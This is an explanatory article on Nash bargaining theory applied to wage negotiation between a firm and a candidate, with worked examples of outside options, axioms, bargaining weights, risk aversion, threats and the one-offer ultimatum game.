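# Nash bargaining between a firm and a candidate when the market sets the outside option

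## The firm, the candidate and the market

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory and economics, studies how two parties divide a gain that neither can have without the other. Wage negotiation is a standard case. A firm with a vacancy and a candidate who can fill it both do better by agreeing on any wage within a certain range than by walking away, but within that range a higher wage benefits the candidate at the firm's expense. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gave the subject its modern form and includes negotiation between an employer and a labour union among its examples.

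The firm and the candidate usually both have alternatives, such as another applicant or another offer. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party would get by leaving the negotiation. Some theories of bargaining imply that every improvement in the candidate's outside option raises the wage, while others imply that many improvements have no effect. A model small enough to work out by hand helps show where these theories differ.

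### Payoffs and the scale from 0 to 3

Benjamin Fish of the University of Michigan and Luke Stark of Western University built such a model to study unfair treatment in hiring. In the game of Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, a firm and a candidate divide one unit of surplus, meaning the total benefit from the candidate's working in the job. The firm moves first and offers a wage *w*, a single number that stands for salary, benefits and everything else of value in the job. The candidate accepts or rejects. If the candidate accepts, the game ends with these payoffs:

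- candidate: *w* − 1
- firm: 2 − *w*

The firm's and the candidate's gains always add up to the surplus of 1. The firm takes all of it at *w* = 1, the candidate takes all of it at *w* = 2, and they split it evenly at *w* = 1.5.

If the candidate rejects, a third player moves. This is the market, which supplies a pair of numbers on the same wage scale: *o(x)* for the candidate and *o(f)* for the firm. The payoffs are then:

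- candidate: *o(x)* − 1
- firm: 2 − *o(f)*

*o(x)* is in effect the wage the candidate would find elsewhere, and *o(f)* is the wage the firm would end up paying for the same work. A higher *o(f)* is worse for the firm. The two numbers can differ. A firm might need 1.9 to replace a candidate who could get only 1.3 from another employer, for instance because searching again costs money.

The market is a player only in a formal sense. Fish and Stark treat it as what game theorists call "Nature", a player that has no aims and only follows a given rule. They assign it no payoffs because a real market is not a single agent and its terms result from other dealings, possibly another equilibrium. The firm and the candidate take the market's two numbers as given.

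The range of *w*, from 0 to 3, comes from the assumption that the firm needs to fill the job and the candidate needs a job, and that each gets a payoff of −1 if that need goes unmet. An agreement raises their total payoff from −2, when both needs are unmet, to 1, and the range covers every way of dividing that gain of 3. At *w* = 0, the candidate gets −1, the same as having no job, and the firm gets 2. At *w* = 3, the candidate gets 2 and the firm gets −1, the same as leaving the job unfilled.

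A candidate who takes the job at a wage below 1 therefore still has a negative payoff. Fish and Stark intend this, because they treat zero as the line between payoffs a person can and cannot accept. They reject the simpler approach of using the salary itself as the candidate's payoff, since a salary is never negative and would hide the need the candidate started with. The wage the parties agree on depends less on where zero is than on the differences between payoffs.

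### Which wages both sides accept

The candidate does at least as well by agreeing as by leaving when *w* − 1 ≥ *o(x)* − 1, or *w* ≥ *o(x)*. The firm does at least as well by agreeing as by leaving when 2 − *w* ≥ 2 − *o(f)*, or *w* ≤ *o(f)*. The wages *o(x)* and *o(f)* are the indifference points, where the candidate and the firm, respectively, are equally well off agreeing or leaving.

A wage *w* suits both sides only if *o(x)* ≤ *w* ≤ *o(f)*, so such a wage exists only if *o(f)* is at least *o(x)*. If the two are equal, exactly one wage works, and the match adds nothing to what the market already offers. If *o(f)* is lower than *o(x)*, no wage works, and both should go to the market. For example, if *o(x)* = 1.7 and *o(f)* = 1.5, leaving gives the candidate 0.7 and the firm 0.5, a total of 1.2, while the match produces only 1.

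The distance *o(f)* − *o(x)* is the net surplus, the amount the match adds beyond both outside options. It can be larger than the unit surplus. If the market offers neither side anything, then *o(x)* = 0 and *o(f)* = 3, so the net surplus is 3, and every wage on the scale leaves at least one side better off than leaving would and neither side worse off.

Most of the bargaining literature uses shares of the surplus instead of a wage scale. In those terms, the candidate's share is *s* = *w* − 1 and the firm's is 1 − *s*. The candidate gets *a* = *o(x)* − 1 from the market, and the firm gets *b* = 2 − *o(f)*. The condition for agreement is then *a* ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − *b*, and the net surplus is 1 − *a* − *b* = 1 − (*o(x)* − 1) − (2 − *o(f)*) = *o(f)* − *o(x)*.

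Two numerical cases will serve from here on. They differ only in how well the candidate could do elsewhere.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's indifference point, *o(x)* | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Firm's indifference point, *o(f)* | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Candidate's payoff from the market, *a* | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Firm's payoff from the market, *b* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Net surplus | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wages both accept | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
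| Candidate's share at those wages | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The even split, *w* = 1.5, lies inside the range in Example 1 but outside it in Example 2, where the candidate will not take 0.5 from the firm because the market offers 0.7.

### Outside option and disagreement point

In applied work the outside options are usually concrete. *Salary Matching and Pay Cut Reduction for Job Seekers with Loss Aversion* (2025), a labour-economics paper in which workers already have jobs, takes the worker's outside option to be keeping their current job and the firm's to be not hiring the candidate. On the scale used here, a firm that leaves the post empty and suffers the full unmet need has *o(f)* = 3. When the model includes future periods, the worker's outside option becomes the future value of staying in the current job or staying unemployed, which is much harder to quantify.

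Much of the dispute over wages comes from confusing the outside option with a closely related idea, the disagreement point. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that follows if the parties fail to agree, and every bargaining solution measures gains from it. Nash took it to be "no cooperation between the bargainers" and set both payoffs to zero there. He did not discuss what the bargainers would do instead of cooperating.

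That turns out to matter, because talks can fail in more than one way. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by three game theorists, separated three:

- One party walks out, and both take their best opportunity elsewhere.
- An outside event that neither controls cuts the talks off. In hiring, a sudden budget freeze would be such an event.
- The talks go on for ever, with no agreement and nobody leaving.

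Each has its own pair of payoffs, and only the walkout directly involves the outside options. Binmore and colleagues observed that wage models commonly ignored timing and put the disagreement point at the walkout payoffs. In Example 1, that means measuring gains from 0.3 for the candidate and 0.1 for the firm. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) calls the practice naive in its abstract and proposes instead that an outside option affects the deal only if its holder would otherwise go elsewhere.

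The practice continues despite the criticism. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a theoretical paper on combining the preferences of several people, includes a wage negotiation between a worker and an employer as one of its cases and labels their outside options the "disagreement alternative" without further argument. That is a reasonable shorthand when negotiations can fail only by someone walking out. Fish and Stark's game is designed this way. One rejection sends both parties to the market at once, with no counter-offer and no waiting, so the outside options and the disagreement point are the same pair of numbers. Ordinary salary negotiations allow a counter-offer, which leaves open whether the outside options should serve as the disagreement point.

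### Strategies and equilibrium

To predict a wage from the rules of a game, we need to know what counts as a stable way of playing it, and that starts with the players' strategies. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), a textbook, defines a strategy as a rule that gives a player's action at every point where that player might have to move, including points that play never reaches. In the hiring game, the firm's strategy is a single number, its offer. The candidate's strategy is a yes or no answer to every possible offer between 0 and 3, although the firm will make only one.

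A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The definition goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). Fish and Stark put it in terms of beliefs, requiring that each player play a best reply to what they believe about the others and that those beliefs be correct at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. They later relax the requirement for those unreached points, which is how mistaken beliefs about the market enter their argument. Because the market has no payoffs, only the firm and the candidate must play best replies.

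In games where players move in turn, Nash equilibrium has a known weakness: it can rest on a threat that a player would not carry out. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a competitor deciding whether to enter a market that one firm has to itself. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can cooperate, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. Suppose the incumbent plans to fight and the competitor stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing course alone. The competitor would get 0 instead of 1, and the incumbent gets 5 whatever it plans to do. But if the competitor did enter, the incumbent would cooperate, since that gives it 2 instead of 0.

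The game theorist Reinhard Selten's remedy was subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's strategy to be the best available after every possible sequence of moves. In the entry game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates. In a short game, one can find such equilibria by working out what the last mover would do in each situation, then what the earlier mover would do expecting that response. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria do not meet this stricter requirement. A candidate's vow to refuse a wage better than any the market offers is an empty threat, like the threat of a price war. Such threats help explain why Fish and Stark's game has infinitely many Nash equilibria.

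### Three things called Nash bargaining

An equilibrium concept, a solution for bargaining problems and a game are all named after Nash, and "Nash bargaining" can mean at least three things in research on wages.

"Nash bargaining" most commonly means the Nash bargaining solution. Nash set out the conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet between two rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes. He proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. He did not describe the offers and replies that might lead to it. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes the Nash solution, or a generalisation of it, as a common assumption in applied economics, with wage bargaining between firms and unions among the typical uses.

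Nash's demand game differs in that it specifies rules and moves. Both players simultaneously demand a share. If the demands fit within what is available, each player gets what they demanded; if not, both get their disagreement payoffs. In Example 1, the market provides those payoffs. If the candidate demands 0.6 and the firm 0.4, they settle at a wage of 1.6. If the firm demands 0.5 instead, the demands total 1.1, so there is no deal and the candidate gets 0.3 and the firm 0.1. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 1 and gives each side at least its market payoff is a Nash equilibrium, so every wage from 1.3 to 1.9 can be an equilibrium outcome. The players can also fail to agree in equilibrium. If each demands the whole unit, either could secure a deal alone only by demanding nothing, which is worse than taking the market payoff.

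In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash derived a solution from axioms and also modelled the negotiation itself as a demand game, intending the two approaches to support each other. The demand game has many equilibria, so to reach a single answer he added a little shared uncertainty about exactly which demands are compatible. Binmore and colleagues show that as this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria that can lead to agreement converge on the Nash bargaining solution.

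Fish and Stark also call their model a Nash bargaining game, but the name is no reason to expect the Nash bargaining solution from it. The firm makes one offer, which the candidate can only accept or reject, so the model is a version of the ultimatum game. Binmore and colleagues left procedures in which only one side makes offers out of their survey, because such models give that side all the bargaining power and don't fit well with what people ordinarily mean by bargaining. Osborne and Rubinstein, who do cover the ultimatum game, stress that the details of the procedure "critically affect the outcome".

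The payoffs and the market's two numbers narrow the wage to a range between the two indifference points, but they don't determine which wage in that range the parties will agree on. In Example 1, wages of 1.35 and 1.85 both leave each side better off than the market would, yet they differ by half of everything the match produces. When the candidate's prospects improve from Example 1 to Example 2, a wage of 1.5 is no longer possible but a wage of 1.8 still is, so whether the wage has to change depends on what the parties would have agreed on in Example 1.

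## Nash's axioms and the split-the-difference wage

To choose one wage from the range that both sides accept, Nash described a negotiation using only the set of payoff pairs the parties can reach by agreeing and the disagreement point, which is the pair they get if they don't agree. The payoffs are utilities, numbers assigned so that the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Nash's axioms, his conditions for a reasonable agreement, refer only to the set of payoff pairs and the disagreement point.

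In the hiring game, a wage gives the candidate *s* and the firm 1 − *s*, so the possible agreements form a straight line on a graph with one party's payoff on each axis. This line is the frontier, the outer edge of what the parties can achieve. Suppose for now that the disagreement point is the pair of market payoffs, *a* and *b*.

### The four axioms

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states four axioms. Nash numbered only three, because he built scale invariance into his definition of utility.

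- Efficiency: the parties never settle on an agreement if another would make one of them better off and neither worse off. This rules out walking away from a match with a positive net surplus, and also rules out wasting part of the surplus on a long stand-off. It does nothing to choose between wages, since every wage on the frontier is efficient.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two parties would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs. This rules out any advantage from being the firm, or from being the better negotiator. Nash read it as an assumption of equal bargaining skill.
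- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the agreement. This rules out arguments that compare the two parties' utilities, such as that the candidate needs the money more. It is also why Fish and Stark's choice of where to put zero has no effect on the wage predicted here.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would agree on a certain wage, and some other wages then become unavailable, they still agree on it. This rules out any influence from wages that nobody was going to agree on. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence", because whether such alternatives really are irrelevant is disputed.

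To prove that these axioms lead to the largest product of gains, Nash chose the zeros and units of utility so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No available pair of payoffs can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a gamble giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the remaining chance would also be available, and the product of its expected payoffs would exceed 1. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where payoffs total 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution in that larger set is (1, 1). Returning to the original set removes only other alternatives, so by the last axiom (1, 1) is still the solution.

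A wage negotiation needs little of Nash's framework. At any wage both sides accept, their gains over the disagreement point add up to the net surplus, and either side could in principle get all of it. The problem is already symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires the gains to be equal.

Money makes splitting the difference simple, as Nash's example of two traders, Bill and Jack, shows. If they can only barter, the product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. If they can also use money, and the same utilities are read as money values, Bill trades just the book for the pen, toy and knife. That trade gains Bill 18 and Jack nothing, so a payment of 9 from Bill to Jack leaves each with a profit of 9. In hiring, the wage serves the same purpose as that payment.

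### Halfway between the indifference points

The candidate's gain over leaving is *w* − *o(x)* and the firm's is *o(f)* − *w*. The Nash bargaining solution maximises their product:

(*o(f)* − *w*)(*w* − *o(x)*)

The derivative with respect to *w* is *o(f)* + *o(x)* − 2*w*, which is zero at

*w* = (*o(f)* + *o(x)*) / 2.

The wage is halfway between the two indifference points. In surplus units, the candidate's share is

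*s* = (1 + *a* − *b*) / 2,

which is the same as *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)/2, the candidate's outside option plus half the net surplus. This is why economists call the prediction split-the-difference.

In Example 1, where the indifference points are 1.3 and 1.9, the predicted wage is 1.6. Each side gains 0.3 over the market, and the product of the gains is 0.09. An even split of the whole unit, at a wage of 1.5, would give gains of 0.2 and 0.4 and a product of 0.08. In Example 2, where the candidate's indifference point is 1.7, the wage is 1.8 and each side gains 0.1.

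Between the two examples, the candidate's outside option improves by 0.4 and the wage rises by 0.2. In general, raising the outside option by one unit raises the wage by half a unit, as long as the match still has a net surplus. The candidate could get one unit more by leaving, but the net surplus is one unit smaller, so the candidate's share of it falls by half a unit.

The firm's indifference point has the same effect on the wage. If replacing the candidate becomes more expensive by 0.1, the wage rises by 0.05. A rise in pay across the whole market moves *o(x)* and *o(f)* up together, so it raises the wage by the full amount, twice as much as an equal rise that comes from a rival offer to one candidate.

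### Bargaining weights

Symmetry is the easiest of the axioms to doubt in a hiring negotiation. Braun, in *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides on job search, asks whether it makes sense when a worker and a firm are so unlike each other. Without symmetry, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted rules. As Kıbrıs explains, each party's gain gets an exponent that stands for its bargaining power, and the exponents add up to 1. If the candidate's weight is β, the rule maximises

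(*s* − *a*)^β (1 − *s* − *b*)^(1 − β).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives β/(*s* − *a*) = (1 − β)/(1 − *s* − *b*). The gains therefore stand in the ratio β to 1 − β, and

*s* = *a* + β(1 − *a* − *b*).

The wage is then *w* = β*o(f)* + (1 − β)*o(x)*, a weighted average of the most the firm would pay and the least the candidate would take. Raising the candidate's outside option by one unit now raises the wage by 1 − β.

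| Candidate's weight, β | Wage in Example 1 | Wage in Example 2 | Rise in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.85 | 0.10 |

A stronger bargainer earns more in both examples but gains less from a better outside option. A candidate with a high β already has a wage close to the firm's limit, which depends on the firm's own outside option. When the candidate's option improves, the net surplus shrinks, and a strong bargainer loses more from this because they take most of that surplus. At β = 0 the wage equals *o(x)* and follows the candidate's option exactly, while at β = 1 it equals *o(f)* and does not depend on the candidate's option.

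Braun derives the same formula for a standard model of job search, in which the wage is γ*p* + (1 − γ)*rU*. Here γ is the worker's bargaining power, *p* is what the worker produces and *rU* is the value, per period, of being unemployed. An unfilled job is worth nothing to the firm in this model, so the firm would pay at most *p*.

The formula separates workers' bargaining power, β, from their outside options, although in everyday speech a good alternative is itself a kind of bargaining power. If wages hardly respond to workers' outside options, the model implies that workers are strong bargainers, even though the same pattern might look like a sign of weakness. The axioms don't determine β, so a researcher has to estimate it or derive it from something else, such as which side is more patient.

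### Risk aversion

So far, each party's utility has equaled its share of the surplus, which makes both parties risk-neutral. A risk-averse party prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average. A standard way to represent this is with a utility that rises more slowly as the share grows, such as the square root of the share.

Suppose both outside options are worth zero in surplus units, so that *o(x)* = 1 and *o(f)* = 2. If both parties are risk-neutral, the candidate gets half the surplus and the wage is 1.5. If the candidate's utility is instead √*s* and the firm's is 1 − *s*, the solution maximises √*s*(1 − *s*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *s* = 2*s*, so the candidate's share falls to 1/3 and the wage to about 1.33. Kıbrıs does the same calculation for a country negotiating a tariff with the European Union, and reports the general result that a party's payoff under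 the Nash solution rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

The result makes sense if each party is weighing a slightly larger share against the risk of ending up with nothing. At an even split, the firm would accept up to a 2% risk of breakdown to gain another 0.01 of the surplus. The candidate would accept only about 1%, because the extra 0.01 adds less to the square root of the candidate's share. When the candidate's share is 1/3, both would accept a risk of about 1.5%.

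A risk-averse candidate with a good outside option has less to lose if the talks fail, so risk aversion lowers the wage less. With the same square-root utility and the market payoffs of Example 1, the wage is about 1.58 instead of 1.6. In Example 2, it is just below 1.8.

This penalty applies when the agreement is certain, like a fixed salary. If part of the pay is risky, such as shares in a start-up, and could leave the candidate worse off than rejecting the offer, a more risk-averse candidate may need better terms to accept.

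For risk aversion to lower the candidate's wage, the firm also has to know about it. Kıbrıs considers a game in which each side declares its own utility function and the Nash solution then divides the surplus based on those declarations. Declaring a square root instead of a straight line lowers a party's share from 1/2 to 1/3 if the other side declares a straight line, and from about 2/3 to 1/2 if the other side declares a square root. Both sides therefore do best to declare a straight line, as if they were risk-neutral, and they split the surplus evenly.

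### A rival set of axioms

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity, and proved that these four axioms also lead to a unique solution. Individual monotonicity means that a party should not end up worse off when new agreements become possible but the best that the other side could hope for stays the same. The Nash solution does not always meet this condition.

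Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could make. On a straight frontier with no other restrictions, that largest gain is the entire net surplus, 1 − *a* − *b*, for both the candidate and the firm. Their actual gains are therefore equal, and the wage is again halfway between *o(x)* and *o(f)*. So accepting the split-the-difference wage for two risk-neutral parties doesn't require choosing between Nash's axioms and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

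The two solutions can differ when the frontier is curved. In the square-root case with outside options of zero, each side's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets √*s* equal to 1 − *s*. Kıbrıs gives each side's payoff as about 0.62. The candidate's share is then 0.38, compared with 0.33 under Nash's solution. Risk aversion lowers the wage under both solutions, but by less under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

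The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can also differ on a straight frontier if some rule cuts off one end of it. Suppose the firm in Example 1 has a pay scale that stops at 1.7. The Nash wage remains 1.6, because the cap rules out only wages the parties would not have agreed on. But the cap reduces the candidate's largest possible gain from 0.6 to 0.4, while the firm's remains 0.6. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both sides then get 60% of their largest gain at a wage of 1.54, so the cap lowers the wage even though the parties would not have reached it. The dispute over "irrelevant" alternatives is about whether this is reasonable. A recruiter who tells a candidate that an offer is already near the top of the band is relying on the Kalai–Smorodinsky view that the cap should affect the wage.

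### When the parties choose their own threats

In 1950, Nash assumed that neither player could affect the other's well-being without consent. He dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended the theory to situations where threats matter. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe the procedure in two stages. First, each player declares what it will do if the talks fail, and these declarations fix the disagreement point. The players then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains relative to that point.

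Suppose the players can pay each other. Let *T* be the largest total payoff they can reach together, and let *D* be the value of a contest in which player 1 tries to maximize player 1's payoff minus player 2's, and player 2 tries to minimize it. Player 1 then gets (*T* + *D*)/2 and player 2 gets (*T* − *D*)/2. The split-the-difference formula has the same form, with *T* = 1 and *D* = *a* − *b*.

Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which both players have two actions. If player 1 takes the first action, players 1 and 2 get either 2 and 1 or −1 and −2, depending on what player 2 does. If player 1 takes the second, they get either −2 and −1 or 1 and 2. Player 1's first action leaves it ahead by 1 whatever player 2 does, so *D* = 1. The highest total payoff is 3, and the solution gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, even though the set of possible payoffs is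 symmetric and each player can guarantee itself an average of 0.

Because the wage depends on *a* − *b*, the firm benefits as much from making the candidate's alternative worse as from making its own better. Suppose the firm in Example 1 could credibly threaten to give the candidate a bad reference if the talks failed. Carrying out the threat would cut the candidate's market payoff from 0.3 to 0.1 and, through legal trouble, the firm's from 0.1 to 0.05. The candidate's share would fall from 0.6 to 0.525. The firm would never face the legal trouble, because the two sides would still agree.

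A threat of this kind works only if it would hurt the other side more than the side making it. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, one player can reduce both players' payoffs from 1 to 0, and the solution still gives each of them 1. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of bargaining among agents who cannot communicate, shows that a player can end up worse off when bargaining starts from chosen threats than in a Nash equilibrium without any agreement. Likewise, if the firm could push the candidate's market payoff down to −0.5 at no cost to itself, the candidate would accept a share of 0.2, less than the 0.3 the market offered before the threat.

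All this assumes that the parties would carry out their threats, which is doubtful when doing so would hurt them and the talks have already failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave Nash's result a firmer basis by moving it to an indefinitely repeated game between two players who can sign contracts. They consider enforcement "much less problematic" there. A firm and a candidate who negotiate only once are not in a repeated game.

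When the market sets the disagreement point, neither the firm nor the candidate can change *o(x)* or *o(f)*, so they have no threats of this kind to choose. Nash's 1950 assumption therefore holds, and his simpler solution is enough. The candidate also cannot raise *o(x)* through further job search. Under split-the-difference, a candidate who could raise it by 0.1 this way would get a wage 0.05 higher without changing employer, and so would be willing to spend up to 0.05 on the search.

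### What the axioms leave open

The axioms apply once someone has chosen a disagreement point. Kıbrıs points out that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point, however different they are in practice. How the parties make offers and what happens while they are still talking can therefore affect the predicted wage only through the possible payoffs or the disagreement point. Binmore and colleagues argue that leaving out the procedure means the assumptions have to be abstract, and that it is often hard to judge whether they fit a given case.

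The choice of disagreement point changes the wage. Suppose a breakdown means a stalemate worth zero to both sides, and the market matters only because either party can leave for it. In Example 1, the Nash solution then gives a wage of 1.5, which both prefer to leaving. In Example 2, the candidate would refuse 1.5. Among the wages the candidate would accept, the product of the payoffs is largest at the lowest, 1.7. With the market payoffs as the disagreement point, the wages were 1.6 and 1.8.

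Both pairs of wages come from the same solution, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, derived that solution from explicit models of offers and counter-offers, but only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". Whether the market payoffs are the proper disagreement point depends on who makes offers, who can reply and when each side can leave.

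## One offer, accept or reject

In Fish and Stark's hiring game, the firm makes a single offer, which the candidate accepts or rejects. Suppose both sides know *o(x)* and *o(f)*, and the match has a positive net surplus.

### The firm's best offer

Backward induction starts from the last decision, which is the candidate's. The candidate accepts any wage above *o(x)* and rejects any wage below it. We assume for now that the candidate also accepts a wage of exactly *o(x)*.

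The firm can work this out before it makes its offer. If it offers less than *o(x)*, the candidate refuses and the firm gets 2 − *o(f)* from the market. If it offers an amount *w* of at least *o(x)*, the candidate accepts and the firm gets 2 − *w*, which is largest at *w* = *o(x)*. Since *o(x)* is below *o(f)*, the firm gets more by hiring at *o(x)* than by going to the market, so it offers exactly *o(x)*.

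In Example 1 the firm offers 1.3. The candidate gets 0.3, the same as from the market, and the firm gets 0.7, 0.6 more than it would get from the market. In Example 2 the firm offers 1.7, the candidate again gets only the market payoff, and the firm gets 0.3, a gain of 0.2. The firm keeps the whole net surplus in both examples. Each offer is the wage that the weighted Nash solution gives when the candidate's weight is zero.

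Between the two examples, the candidate's outside option and the wage both rise by 0.4, which is twice the wage increase under split-the-difference. The firm offers the lowest wage the candidate will accept, so any change in that minimum changes the wage by the same amount. The firm's own outside option doesn't affect the wage here. If replacing the candidate in Example 1 cost 1.6 instead of 1.9, the offer would still be 1.3.

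A candidate in this position has good reason to look for a better outside offer but very little reason to become more useful to this firm. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, analyses the second problem, the weak incentive to become more useful, as the "holdup game", in which the responder first chooses how much effort to put into enlarging the sum that the two will divide. Suppose the candidate in Example 1 could spend 0.2 on learning the firm's in-house software, which would add 0.3 to what the match produces and nothing to the candidate's value elsewhere. The firm would still offer 1.3, so the candidate would lose the 0.2 and therefore doesn't invest, although the two together would have gained 0.1. If they split the difference instead, the candidate would still not invest, because 0.2 would bring back only 0.15. As Osborne points out, the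 problem arises even when the proposer takes only some of the extra.

### Why the candidate accepts when indifferent

An equilibrium exists only if the candidate accepts an offer of exactly *o(x)*. Suppose the candidate in Example 1 refused 1.3 and accepted anything higher. The firm could hire at 1.32, but 1.31 would be cheaper, and it could always halve the premium over 1.3 and still hire. The firm would therefore have no best offer. Osborne gives this argument for the ordinary ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

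In equilibrium, the candidate accepts an offer of 1.3 for certain. If the candidate accepted it only nine times out of ten, the firm would expect 0.64 from offering 1.3 but could get almost 0.7 by offering slightly more, which the candidate would be sure to accept.

Actual wages move in steps, which leaves the equilibrium wage slightly indeterminate. Osborne and Rubinstein show that when the players divide indivisible units, the ultimatum game has two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one the responder accepts an offer of zero, and in the other the responder rejects zero and gets one unit. If wages in Example 1 came in steps of 0.01, the candidate could hold out for 1.31, so how the candidate responds when indifferent changes the wage by at most one step.

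### Threats that support other wages

Nash equilibrium alone allows many more wages. Suppose the candidate in Example 1 vows to refuse anything below 1.8, and the firm believes it. The firm gets 0.2 if it offers 1.8, but only the market's 0.1 if it offers less and the candidate refuses. So it offers 1.8, the candidate accepts, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone. The same argument works for every wage that both sides accept, which in Example 1 means every wage from 1.3 to 1.9.

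Some Nash equilibria end without agreement. Suppose the candidate vows to refuse every wage below 1.9 and the firm offers 1.0. Refusing is the candidate's best response to that offer, and the firm has nothing to gain by changing it, because any wage the candidate would accept leaves the firm with at most 0.1. Both go to the market and forgo a net surplus of 0.6. Osborne and Rubinstein find the same pattern in a game small enough to list in full. One player proposes how to divide two indivisible units, and the other has eight possible strategies, one for each way of answering yes or no to the three possible proposals. Each of the three divisions is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, and so is disagreement.

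These equilibria differ in whether the candidate would carry out the vow. In Example 1, a vow to refuse 1.2 is credible because the market offers 1.3, but a vow to refuse 1.5 is not, because the candidate would lose 0.2 by refusing once the firm has made that offer. Subgame perfection rules out every vow to refuse a wage above *o(x)*, leaving only the equilibrium in which the firm pays *o(x)*.

Stanford University's *Game Theory Refresher* explains that in the ordinary ultimatum game, accepting every offer is a weakly dominant strategy for the responder, meaning it never does worse than refusing and sometimes does better. In the hiring game, the equivalent strategy is to accept every wage of at least *o(x)* and refuse the rest. Like the incumbent's planned price war, a candidate's vow to hold out for more can be part of a Nash equilibrium because, if the vow works, the candidate never has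 to carry it out.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, study players who learn from experience under constant random disturbance. They argue that responders are more error-prone than proposers because responders lose less from a mistake. With the numbers in Example 1, a candidate who wrongly refuses 1.35 loses 0.05, while the firm loses 0.55, so firms have a much stronger reason to learn to avoid refusals than candidates have to learn to stop refusing. They find that such learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, and they advise against relying on the subgame-perfect equilibrium alone to predict laboratory behaviour.

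In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, a follow-up to Fish and Stark's paper, Kamp and Fish (2024) obtain a related result for a learning algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. It keeps choosing the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty term added to the calculation. In a bargaining game with two players and finitely many rounds, the algorithm can settle on Nash equilibria with very unequal shares, and where it settles depends on its starting point and how it breaks ties. Both results weaken the case for treating *o(x)* as the only wage that experienced players could reach, though neither makes 1.8 more likely than 1.3 in a particular negotiation.

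A candidate might also refuse a low wage without bluffing. Osborne considers players who dislike inequality, so their utility falls as the gap between the two payoffs grows. If the market is worth zero to both sides in surplus units, and the candidate loses half a unit of utility for each unit of difference, then a share *s* below one half is worth *s* − 0.5(1 − 2*s*), or 2*s* − 0.5. This is positive only when *s* exceeds 0.25. The candidate's vow to refuse a wage of 1.2 is now credible, so a firm that cares only about its own payoff offers 1.25 instead of 1, and the candidate accepts. Osborne notes that getting refusals in equilibrium requires the further assumption that the proposer doesn't know how strongly this responder dislikes inequality.

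### When the market is better than the match

If *o(f)* is below *o(x)*, no wage suits both sides. In the earlier case with *o(x)* = 1.7 and *o(f)* = 1.5, the firm therefore makes an offer it expects the candidate to refuse.

Fish and Stark treat this case in their Proposition 3.2. Suppose both sides are right about both outside options and *o(f)* is no higher than *o(x)*. Then it is a Nash equilibrium for the firm to offer any wage up to *o(f)* and for the candidate to accept only a wage of at least *o(x)*. Their proof checks each side in turn:

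- The candidate chooses between the offer and *o(x)*, so accepting only what matches or beats *o(x)* is a best reply.
- The firm cannot end up with more than 2 − *o(f)*. If it offers more than *o(f)*, either the candidate refuses, which gives the firm exactly that amount, or the candidate accepts and the firm gets less. If it offers *o(f)* or less, the candidate refuses, except when the offer equals both outside options, and then the firm gets 2 − *o(f)* by hiring.

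Every offer from 0 to 1.5 is therefore equally good for the firm in the numerical case. The candidate earns 1.7 elsewhere whatever the firm offers, so the offer doesn't indicate what the candidate will earn.

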